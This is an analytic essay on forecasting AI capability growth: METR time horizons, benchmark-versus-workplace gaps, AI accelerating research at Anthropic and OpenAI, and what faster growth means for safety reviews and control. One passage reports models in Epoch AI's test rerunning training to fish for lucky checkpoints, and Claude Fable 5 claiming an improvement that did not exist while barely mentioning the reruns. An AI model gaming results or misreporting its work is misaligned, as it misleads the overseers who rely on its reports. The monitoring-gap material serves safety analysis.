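METR's tasks could have produced a similar bend. The shortest tasks are single steps, and the longer ones require many steps in a row. If an AI's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on single-step tasks rises by five points, but its score on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement could therefore look faster once models moved on to the longer tasks. The ECI and the time horizon may have sped up together for this reason, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. But with the single-step tasks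 excluded, METR's trend for 2023 to 2025 agreed with the earlier record, which counts against this explanation. The explanation would also account for only one bend, not a second speed-up on the same tasks.

The time horizon may have this problem too, because although hours have a true zero and equal units, they measure how long people take, not how capable they are. A child who hasn't memorised the times tables may need ten times as long as an adult for the same sum, without the adult being ten times as intelligent. If each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time people need by the same factor, an AI that improves by one unit a year will have an exponentially growing horizon because of how people slow down on hard problems.

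Treating hours as units of capability also gives odd results. METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. By that measure, this one update added more capability than all previous progress in AI.

A better reason to measure tasks in hours is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so hours may measure usefulness. But an AI that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much. Someone might get most of the value from the short tasks, or none until the AI could finish the whole project.

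### What survives a change of scale

If a researcher replaces the horizon h with another quantity g(h) that always rises when h does, such as its logarithm, every model keeps its place in the ranking. The date on which AI passes a threshold also stays the same, because h reaches 167 hours when g(h) reaches g(167). Nor does the change affect a forecast that the horizon will be 400 hours in November 2027, since METR can check it without knowing what capability really is.

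Whether growth is linear, exponential or accelerating depends on g, so "AI capability is growing exponentially" is meaningful only if it names the measure. A forecast such as "AI will complete half of all one-month software tasks by 2028" needs no such addition.

Even a prediction of infinity can depend on the scale. Suppose an AI makes uncaught, fatal mistakes at random, at an average rate of m per hour of human work. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then e^(−mt), so its 50% horizon is

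h = ln 2/m

If the error rate m starts at 0.12 and falls by 0.01 every month, the horizon is about 6 hours at the start, 12 hours after six months and 69 hours after eleven. After twelve months m reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The horizon follows exactly the hyperbolic curve, while the error rate falls in a straight line to zero. If m instead halved at regular intervals, the horizon would grow exponentially and never become infinite.

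Ord also notes that a time horizon could become infinite when a system merely becomes fully reliable on one kind of task. A spreadsheet program can add a column of numbers that would take a person years, and it would do equally well if the column were a thousand times longer. Its horizon for addition is limited only by the computer's memory and the chance of a hardware fault, but it is not a superintelligence. An infinite horizon is impressive only if the tasks used to measure it cover most of what people do.

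An AI's time horizon can become infinite even if the AI still makes mistakes. If it makes one mistake an hour and catches 90% of them, its horizon is about 7 hours. If it catches 99%, the horizon is about 69 hours, and if it catches them all, the horizon is infinite. So the horizon can rise without limit on work where mistakes are easy to spot, and stay short on other work.

### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

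Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That follows only if the horizons carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they carry over badly, even to AI research. He compared benchmark horizons at 80% success with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs on their own staff's tasks.

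| Benchmark horizon at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the same models' ECI scores | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimated for the best models on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. That row is the least fair comparison because it sets the best models from any company against the ones OpenAI and Google were using. If the first row uses the same internal figures, the benchmark horizon for their own models was between six and seven hours.

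OpenAI's data allow a rough check. *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

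Treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 that Naam's ratios imply, so his estimate of the gap looks reasonable for OpenAI. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. The last row seems to support his claim.

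But that row extrapolates to tasks much shorter than the ones in the data, and small changes in the data can overturn it. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, and the doubling time under five months. A lower success rate gives a longer horizon here because it makes the fitted curve steeper. The 35% and 50% rows depend less on extrapolation, and they show growth not much slower than on METR's tasks.

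OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The success rates understate progress if researchers assign harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks agents do well and assign more of those.

One of the three replies Naam records to his argument is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. He estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, and METR has few reliable measurements of horizons that long, so the figure of 26.7 hours is especially uncertain. For comparison, the reported 40-hour horizon at 50% success probably corresponds to only seven to ten hours at 80%.

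Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data, so nobody outside the company can tell. A large lead could explain part of the gap in the last row of his table, but not the gap between how OpenAI's models perform on benchmarks and how the same models perform at work.

The third reply concerns impossible tasks. Suppose 15% of real assignments can't succeed, perhaps because the request rests on a mistake. To complete 80% of all assignments, an AI then has to complete 94% of the possible ones. With β at 1 in METR's formula, its 80% horizon is a quarter of what it would be if every task were possible. If 20% were impossible, no AI could reach 80% at any task length. The 80% horizon is therefore an unreliable way to compare test tasks, which people have usually shown to be possible, with the assignments researchers receive.

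Success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to watch training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those to write code for running and serving models. An earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Such a system could still fail most assignments that take four to eight hours, if many of them are poorly defined or of a kind it does badly.

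### Tasks that an AI can check for itself

Benchmarks seem to greatly understate AI time horizons on some work. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, estimated in March 2026 that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and need no new ideas, than on METR's suite. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says a gap of well over 100 times is plausible. Its author had previously expected a gap of about four times. Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would be 240 hours, or six working weeks.

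This is because an AI can write a set of tests and then keep changing its program until it passes them. A bad decision usually wastes only time, because a test fails and the AI tries again. Easy checking also helps earlier, when a company trains the model, but Redwood thinks it helps more during the task. It sees a larger difference between work an AI can check by itself and work only its trainers can check than between work only its trainers can check and work that is hard for anyone to check.

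The author tried this on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The AI made what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of useful progress, though the code was poor and it needed occasional reminders about its priorities. On an AI research task, which was to improve something people had already optimised well, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

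Redwood believes that growth on easily checked tasks is already superexponential, because an AI that can keep noticing and fixing its mistakes can work on tasks of any length. It expected a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If that is right, the accelerating curve describes easily checked tasks well but could still be wrong about other work, just as the spreadsheet's infinite horizon applies only to arithmetic.

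### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update added tasks where success is harder to define. In one, models designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

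METR had seen the same weakness in individual models. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By September a successor, Mythos 5.2, did substantially better on tasks that are easy to check, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

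General scores can hide such differences. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the ECI, but Fable scored 17 points higher on this work. So even rankings, the safest use of a general score, may not carry over to a particular job.

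These results all show how good models are now. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse models being worse at something with models improving slowly at it. He cites LMCA, a benchmark from Redwood with more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models both rate the arguments, and a model scores well if its ratings are close to the experts'. If the trend since 2023 continued, models would match experts in the first half of 2028. In law, GPT-5.4 completed none of a set of realistic tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

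This is good evidence that progress extends beyond mathematics and programming. But Todd could only plot these skills once someone had turned them into scores, and scoring may leave out the parts that are hardest to check. For example, an AI could learn to rate arguments as experts do without being able to produce a good new one. Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

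### Whether the gaps shift the curve or change its slope

If AI's horizon on real work is always 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, the two trends are parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. The real-work trend is five doublings behind, which is 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Redwood's factor of 20 in the other direction puts easily checked software about 16 months ahead of the benchmark trend. Gaps this large matter to anyone planning for a particular year, but they don't change the kind of growth.

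The effect of a constant gap between tests and real work depends on the curve. Under exponential growth, the gap delays every milestone by 18 months. Under a logistic curve, it makes the ceiling 33 times lower, so AI may never reach a milestone on real work that it reaches on tests. Under a hyperbolic curve, it doesn't change the end date, because a curve that goes to infinity on a given date still does so when divided by 33.

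A growing gap has different consequences. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months on easily checked tasks but every 7.2 months on tasks that need judgement. Both trends are exponential, but the ratio between the two horizons grows tenfold in two years. The curve for judgement tasks would be of a different type only if its growth rate kept rising or falling.

For AI companies' internal work as a whole, the evidence slightly favors a mostly constant gap between benchmark and internal horizons. At 50% success, OpenAI's internal horizon in March was 51 minutes and the longest benchmark horizon, Opus 4.6's, was 12 hours, a 14-fold difference. In October, the internal horizon was 2.2 hours and the longest benchmark horizon was about 40 hours, an 18-fold difference. Redwood guessed in March that the gap was only a factor of two or three, but it also saw no sign that the gap was growing rapidly.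 These comparisons mix companies and test suites, and the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 alone was wide enough to hide a substantial change in the gap.

At 80% success, the same comparison supports Naam. The gap was roughly 9-fold to 14-fold in March and 24-fold to 37-fold in October. But if one success rate changed by five points, the horizon would be 36 minutes and the October gap would be 11-fold to 17-fold, hardly larger than in March. OpenAI could settle much of this by running old and new agents on one fixed set of internal assignments, including many that take less than an hour.

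Judgement is more likely to show a real difference in slope. Redwood finds that taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than general ability to carry out tasks. It suspects that, outside heavily trained fields, they depend mainly on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, where progress may be two to three times slower than overall. Epoch AI likewise cautions that the three measures that sped up around 2024 come mostly from programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. The acceleration that favours the steeper curves may therefore be limited to work that is easier to verify, so a forecast for AI research depends on how much of that research is work of this kind.

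## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI progress sped up around 2024. A switch to a steeper exponential fits the data about as well as a curve that keeps accelerating, but the two imply different causes. If progress sped up because companies bought more chips or invented reasoning models, it will accelerate again only after another change of that size. If better AI makes research faster, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and growth can keep accelerating without further outside changes. In 2026 METR looked for this feedback inside Anthropic.

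### Why a one-off boost fades

Evidence that AI speeds up research does not by itself show that growth will keep accelerating. Suppose software efficiency doubled every six months before AI helped, with research staff growing just fast enough to maintain that pace as ideas got harder to find. AI then makes the researchers 2.4 times as productive. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5 in the idea-production equation, progress is twice as fast at first, and its later pace depends on whether AI's help keeps growing.

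| AI's effect on researchers' productivity | Pace at first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2.4 times | 2 times the old pace | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Grows 2.4-fold every year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grows by 54% with each doubling of software efficiency | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A fixed boost from AI speeds up software progress only temporarily, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. The software stays about a year ahead of schedule, but its growth rate drifts back to the old one. AI's help has to keep growing to hold the doubled pace and produce a steeper exponential, a point Cotra makes about Anthropic. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if that help increases quickly enough as the software becomes more efficient, while weaker feedback makes the exponential steeper.

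### METR's investigation of Anthropic

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the investigation. The team reviewed benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR worked from records and did not try the unreleased models itself. It dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

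METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. The interval around that figure, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the size of the speed-up depends partly on the choice of scale. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

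Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Adding the recent unreleased models makes that harder to believe, and it raised the estimate to 1.9 from Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. AP (2026) summarised the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Much of the evidence comes from work with clear answers, so it may not apply to the parts of research that depend on judgement.

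Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect details that could speed up other developers. METR kept control of its conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore debate the benchmark trend, but they cannot check much of the other evidence.

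Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

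### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

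In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It also doesn't contradict a twofold speed-up of the company as a whole, because research labour is only one of the things that progress depends on. Cotra works backwards from the twofold figure:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
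2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the required increase in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. After months of faster progress, the remaining ideas are harder to find, so the increase now has to be larger, perhaps 10 times.

That is close to the staff's answer of 12, but Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and her assumptions allow such a wide range that the agreement proves little.

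Computing power for experiments could explain part of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to do it. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

To make software progress 2.5 times as fast through labour alone, AI would have to multiply labour by 5.3. If experiment compute grows in step with labour, multiplying both by 2.5 is enough. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this growth in compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, and its actual spending on experiments could have been different. But METR's confident finding about computing power concerned training, so it does not rule out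 his explanation.

nostalgebraist, who traced one speed-up at OpenAI in 2024 and a similar one at Anthropic in late 2025, doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain either. In 2024 coding agents were too weak for anyone to credit them, and companies had just begun training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, and that it rose in a straight line. Had AI assistance added a second doubling on top of reasoning, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist sees no sign of this.

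This account fits several of METR's own observations. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. The estimate is also lower when other companies' models are included, which suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up. And because OpenAI's faster pace lasted after 2024 without much help from agents, a sustained fast pace is not by itself a sign of feedback. METR's reasons for thinking that AI had become the main cause by October are redacted, so outsiders cannot weigh them against nostalgebraist's explanation.

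### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much research its staff and agents do. In September the company said that its agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the agents would quadruple the company's research labour. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then be 2.1 times as fast, and under Cotra's assumptions overall progress would be 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast.

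That calculation is generous, because researchers can give agents work they would not have thought worth doing themselves. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, though it said the results were consistent with agents "meaningfully accelerating research progress". It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's November update covers the use of agents and their cost relative to human labour, how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run, and an internal version of the ECI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day, and that OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development. The agents use computing power that could otherwise go to training or experiments.

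The ECI trend is the most useful of these measures for choosing a growth curve, because the others can rise steeply while models improve at the same rate as before, for instance if researchers learn nothing from most of the extra experiments.

### A test of AI as an independent researcher

AI agents do much worse at carrying out a whole research project on their own than the companies' internal figures might suggest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked each to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent technique invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The SDPO paper was too new for either model to have seen it, and the models had no internet access.

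GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of the improvement that SDPO gave, apparently by copying older methods. Its technique also made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model claimed that it did. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up. A person would have to check every result before using it, which would cancel some of the time saved.

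GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and got the highest score with a partial copy of its method, but it did not fully solve the task. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Carrying out a research idea is therefore difficult, as well as coming up with one.

This is a single task, and it is hard because SDPO was among the human ideas that worked well enough to publish. Owen and Bye also note that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

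These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. An AI that can write the code for an experiment in an hour is very useful to a person who knows which experiment to run, even if the AI chooses experiments badly on its own. METR's evidence so far is also mainly about AI helping people, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training. But the explosion models in which AI does all the research assume that AI can do a kind of work that agents did not do in Epoch AI's test.

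### Estimating the returns to software research

If AI took over the research, progress on fixed hardware would accelerate only if the ratio λ/β were above 1. Researchers can estimate this ratio from past data, because when research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency grows at λ/β times that rate. For example, if efficiency doubles every six months while research effort doubles every year, the ratio is 2. Forethought collected estimates of how quickly efficiency had improved, most of which measured how much less computing power a later system needed to match an earlier one.

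| Field | Doubling time of efficiency |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 15 to 16 months |
| Translation | 4 to 6 months |
| Playing Go | 4 months |
| Training language models | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |
| Running language models, by cost | 3.6 months |

Forethought settled on about six months for language models. The eight-month figure leaves out improvements made after the main training, and the 3.6-month figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought then compared its estimate with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than effort, which would put the ratio above 1. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite are also above 1, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9.

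The uncertainty is large enough to reverse the conclusion. If research effort doubled every year, the interval of 5 to 14 months for training language models would give ratios from 2.4 down to 0.86. Efficiency is also a narrow measure. Forethought thinks new abilities have done more to make AI useful than more efficient versions of old ones, so the true returns could be higher. On the other hand, it also looked at computer algorithms in general, and close to half of the types had barely improved in decades.

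### Whether experiments would hold back the rest

Counting only researchers credits them with progress that also depended on growing computing power. Suppose experiment compute grew at the same rate as research staff, and Greenblatt's formula is right. If AI then multiplied labour while computing power stayed fixed, total research effort would grow only 55% as fast as labour. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.66 and 1.05, and progress would slow down in most of that range.

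The main reply is that better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind, so both inputs grow and the ratio returns to its original range. This reply fails if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, the obstacle that Chan and colleagues raised.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks METR's findings show that better models add much more research labour than he had expected. He also thinks the findings rule out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, because the pace of progress has already doubled without computing power holding it back. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of experiments will matter later, and he raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately. METR found no obvious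 obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

Tadepalli's argument weakens Davidson's inference. If Anthropic increased its experiment compute as fast as AI increased its labour, the past year doesn't show what happens when labour grows faster than experiment compute. That would become clear when chip supplies could no longer keep up. Davidson also points out that the case for faster progress doesn't depend on AI having added much labour. If it added little, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which is evidence for higher returns.

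### Whether the speed-up grows with capability

The evidence fits a faster exponential, with AI causing a growing share of the speedup, better than it fits growth that is already faster than exponential. METR's benchmark analysis compares one rate before October 2025 with one faster rate after it. If METR is right that other causes mattered a lot in late 2025 and that AI had mostly replaced them a year later, AI's contribution grew considerably over that year. The total pace could still have stayed at about double the earlier rate, because the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew.

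Feedback would produce a growing contribution from AI, so METR's report makes the accelerating curves more plausible. Lifland and colleagues go further and infer that each additional ECI point has recently been adding more to research productivity than the one before. But that inference relies on METR's subjective estimate of AI's share of the speed-up. If reinforcement learning or experiment compute caused more of the speed-up than METR estimated, AI's help may have grown much less.

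A year is also too short to tell whether AI's help is staying fixed, growing steadily or growing with efficiency. In the example of the doubled pace, progress six months after the boost would be running at 1.5, 2 or 2.8 times the old rate, respectively. All three are within the range of 1.3 to 3 that would not have surprised METR. Steady growth in computing power would bring the overall figures even closer together. By late 2027, a new measurement at Anthropic could probably show whether the pace had doubled again, though it might still not show whether the original boost was fading.

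## What each curve means for safety analysis

Safety analysts measure what an AI model can do, test how it behaves and judge whether the case for its safety holds. Progress makes this harder when they run out of tests that are hard enough, when models change before reviews finish, and when a model becomes able to do something that its safety case said it could not. The growth curve affects how soon each problem arises and whether analysts can catch up afterwards.

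### Tests that run out

When models solve nearly all the tasks in an ordinary benchmark, the best models' scores bunch together near the maximum. METR's time horizon estimate instead loses its upper limit, because too few tasks are left that the models fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the hardest tasks took people about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, could move to eight or 20 hours if a single task were added or removed.

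Anyone arguing that a model is safe because it is weak needs an upper limit on its capabilities. METR hoped to get one quickly from its June tests of Mythos 5, but couldn't. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model make poor choices, the results fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic had supplied a little more evidence for the same conclusion. So when tests can't establish an upper limit, the growth curve becomes part of the case for safety, at the point when evaluators are least able to check whether models still follow it.

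Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an equally challenging task a year later takes a person ten times as long and costs ten times as much. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach 600 hours, or 3.6 working months, around January 2028. After that, the horizon would double in less time than a person takes to finish one task of that length. With a seven-month doubling time, this point would come around September 2029.

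Estimating the human times, as METR now mostly does, avoids the wait but makes the results less certain. In the full title of METR's November account, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Anthropic has the same problem with its own tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. The company still rated that risk "low", but with less confidence than before.

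Tests of hacking ability have also quickly become too easy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. AISI reports that no model had beaten even its small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes this range as having no deliberately planted way in.

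According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that they had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

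Success on the range went from never to always between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with no model in between that succeeded some of the time, so the range was useful for measuring progress only very briefly. The result doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended company, because AISI switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

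The two successful models still differed in speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Evaluators can therefore keep getting some use from a test after the success rate reaches 100% by recording these figures, but they won't learn which harder networks the model could beat.

A new test has to be hard enough to challenge the models that will exist while it is in use. Suppose evaluators need five months to build a test and want it to be useful for a year after that, so it has to challenge the models of 17 months from now. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the test needs tasks about 5 times as long as today's best models can manage. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the tasks need to be 26 times as long, and if each doubling also takes 8% less time than the last, 52 times as long. Hacking ability may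 not grow at the same rate as the time horizon, but evaluators can do the same calculation with its own growth rate.

### Reviews that finish too late

If a safety review takes six months from the first test to the published findings, the best available horizon grows in that time by a factor of 2^(6/D), where D is the doubling time in months. The factor is 1.8 if D is 7, 2.6 if D is 4.3 and 3.2 if D is 3.6. The table extends this to four consecutive six-month reviews.

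| Growth of the time horizon | During the first review | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 1.8-fold | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | 2.6-fold | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Each doubling 8% shorter | 3.3-fold | 4.0 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 80 hours | 1.8-fold | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
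| Logarithmic | 1.9-fold | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

In the last three rows, the horizon starts at 40 hours and initially grows as fast as it would with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The logarithmic row uses h = 40 + 92·ln(1 + t), with h in hours and t in years.

A company can learn little about later growth from its first review, because the curves diverge only later. By the first review, an exponential that doubles every seven months has grown 3.2-fold. A logistic curve has grown by about the same amount, and a curve with a shrinking doubling time has grown barely more. A company whose reviews keep up reasonably well today therefore can't assume that the same schedule will work in two years.

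Actual reviews have taken less than six months, but still long enough for the problem to arise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. The assessment window closed on 16 March, and the report came out on 19 May. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows 1.5-fold between those dates.

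Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July, so it didn't cover Opus 5, which came out later. METR published reviews of the report on 20 October and 5 November, 97 and 113 days after 15 July, which is long enough for 1.8-fold and twofold growth. Ordinary measurements can also arrive late. METR warns that, because its capacity is limited, it may not measure a public model until some time after release, or may skip it altogether.

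These multiples refer to hours of human work, and the kink that Nguyen and Fithian found shows that equal multiples aren't always equal steps in difficulty for AI. The best models are now past that range, but nobody has good data on whether the relation between human hours and difficulty for AI stays regular for tasks that take people several weeks.

If a company wants the best horizon to grow no more than 1.5-fold during a review, it has about four months to finish the review when the doubling time is seven months, and about two months when it is 3.6 months. If doubling times shrink as in the table, a review that starts a year and a half later would have to finish in only about five or six weeks.

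Better access could shorten reviews. The October review, self-described as "relatively lightweight", rested solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a newer arrangement that lets METR's researchers use Anthropic's internal systems. They may spend less time waiting for documents, but they will still need time to run experiments and agree on what the results mean.

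Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to evaluate, monitor and stop it:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap G between AI capability, C_AI, and the capacity for control, C_control, widens whenever C_AI grows faster. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have had room to spare. Even with a measure, whether the gap is widening can depend on whether one compares the two by ratio or by difference. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a four-month review, analysts might finish work on a model with a 40-hour time horizon when the best model has reached 86 hours. A year later, the figures would be about 400 and 870 hours. The ratio would still be about 2.2, but the difference would have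 grown from 46 hours to about 470.

### Arguments that expire

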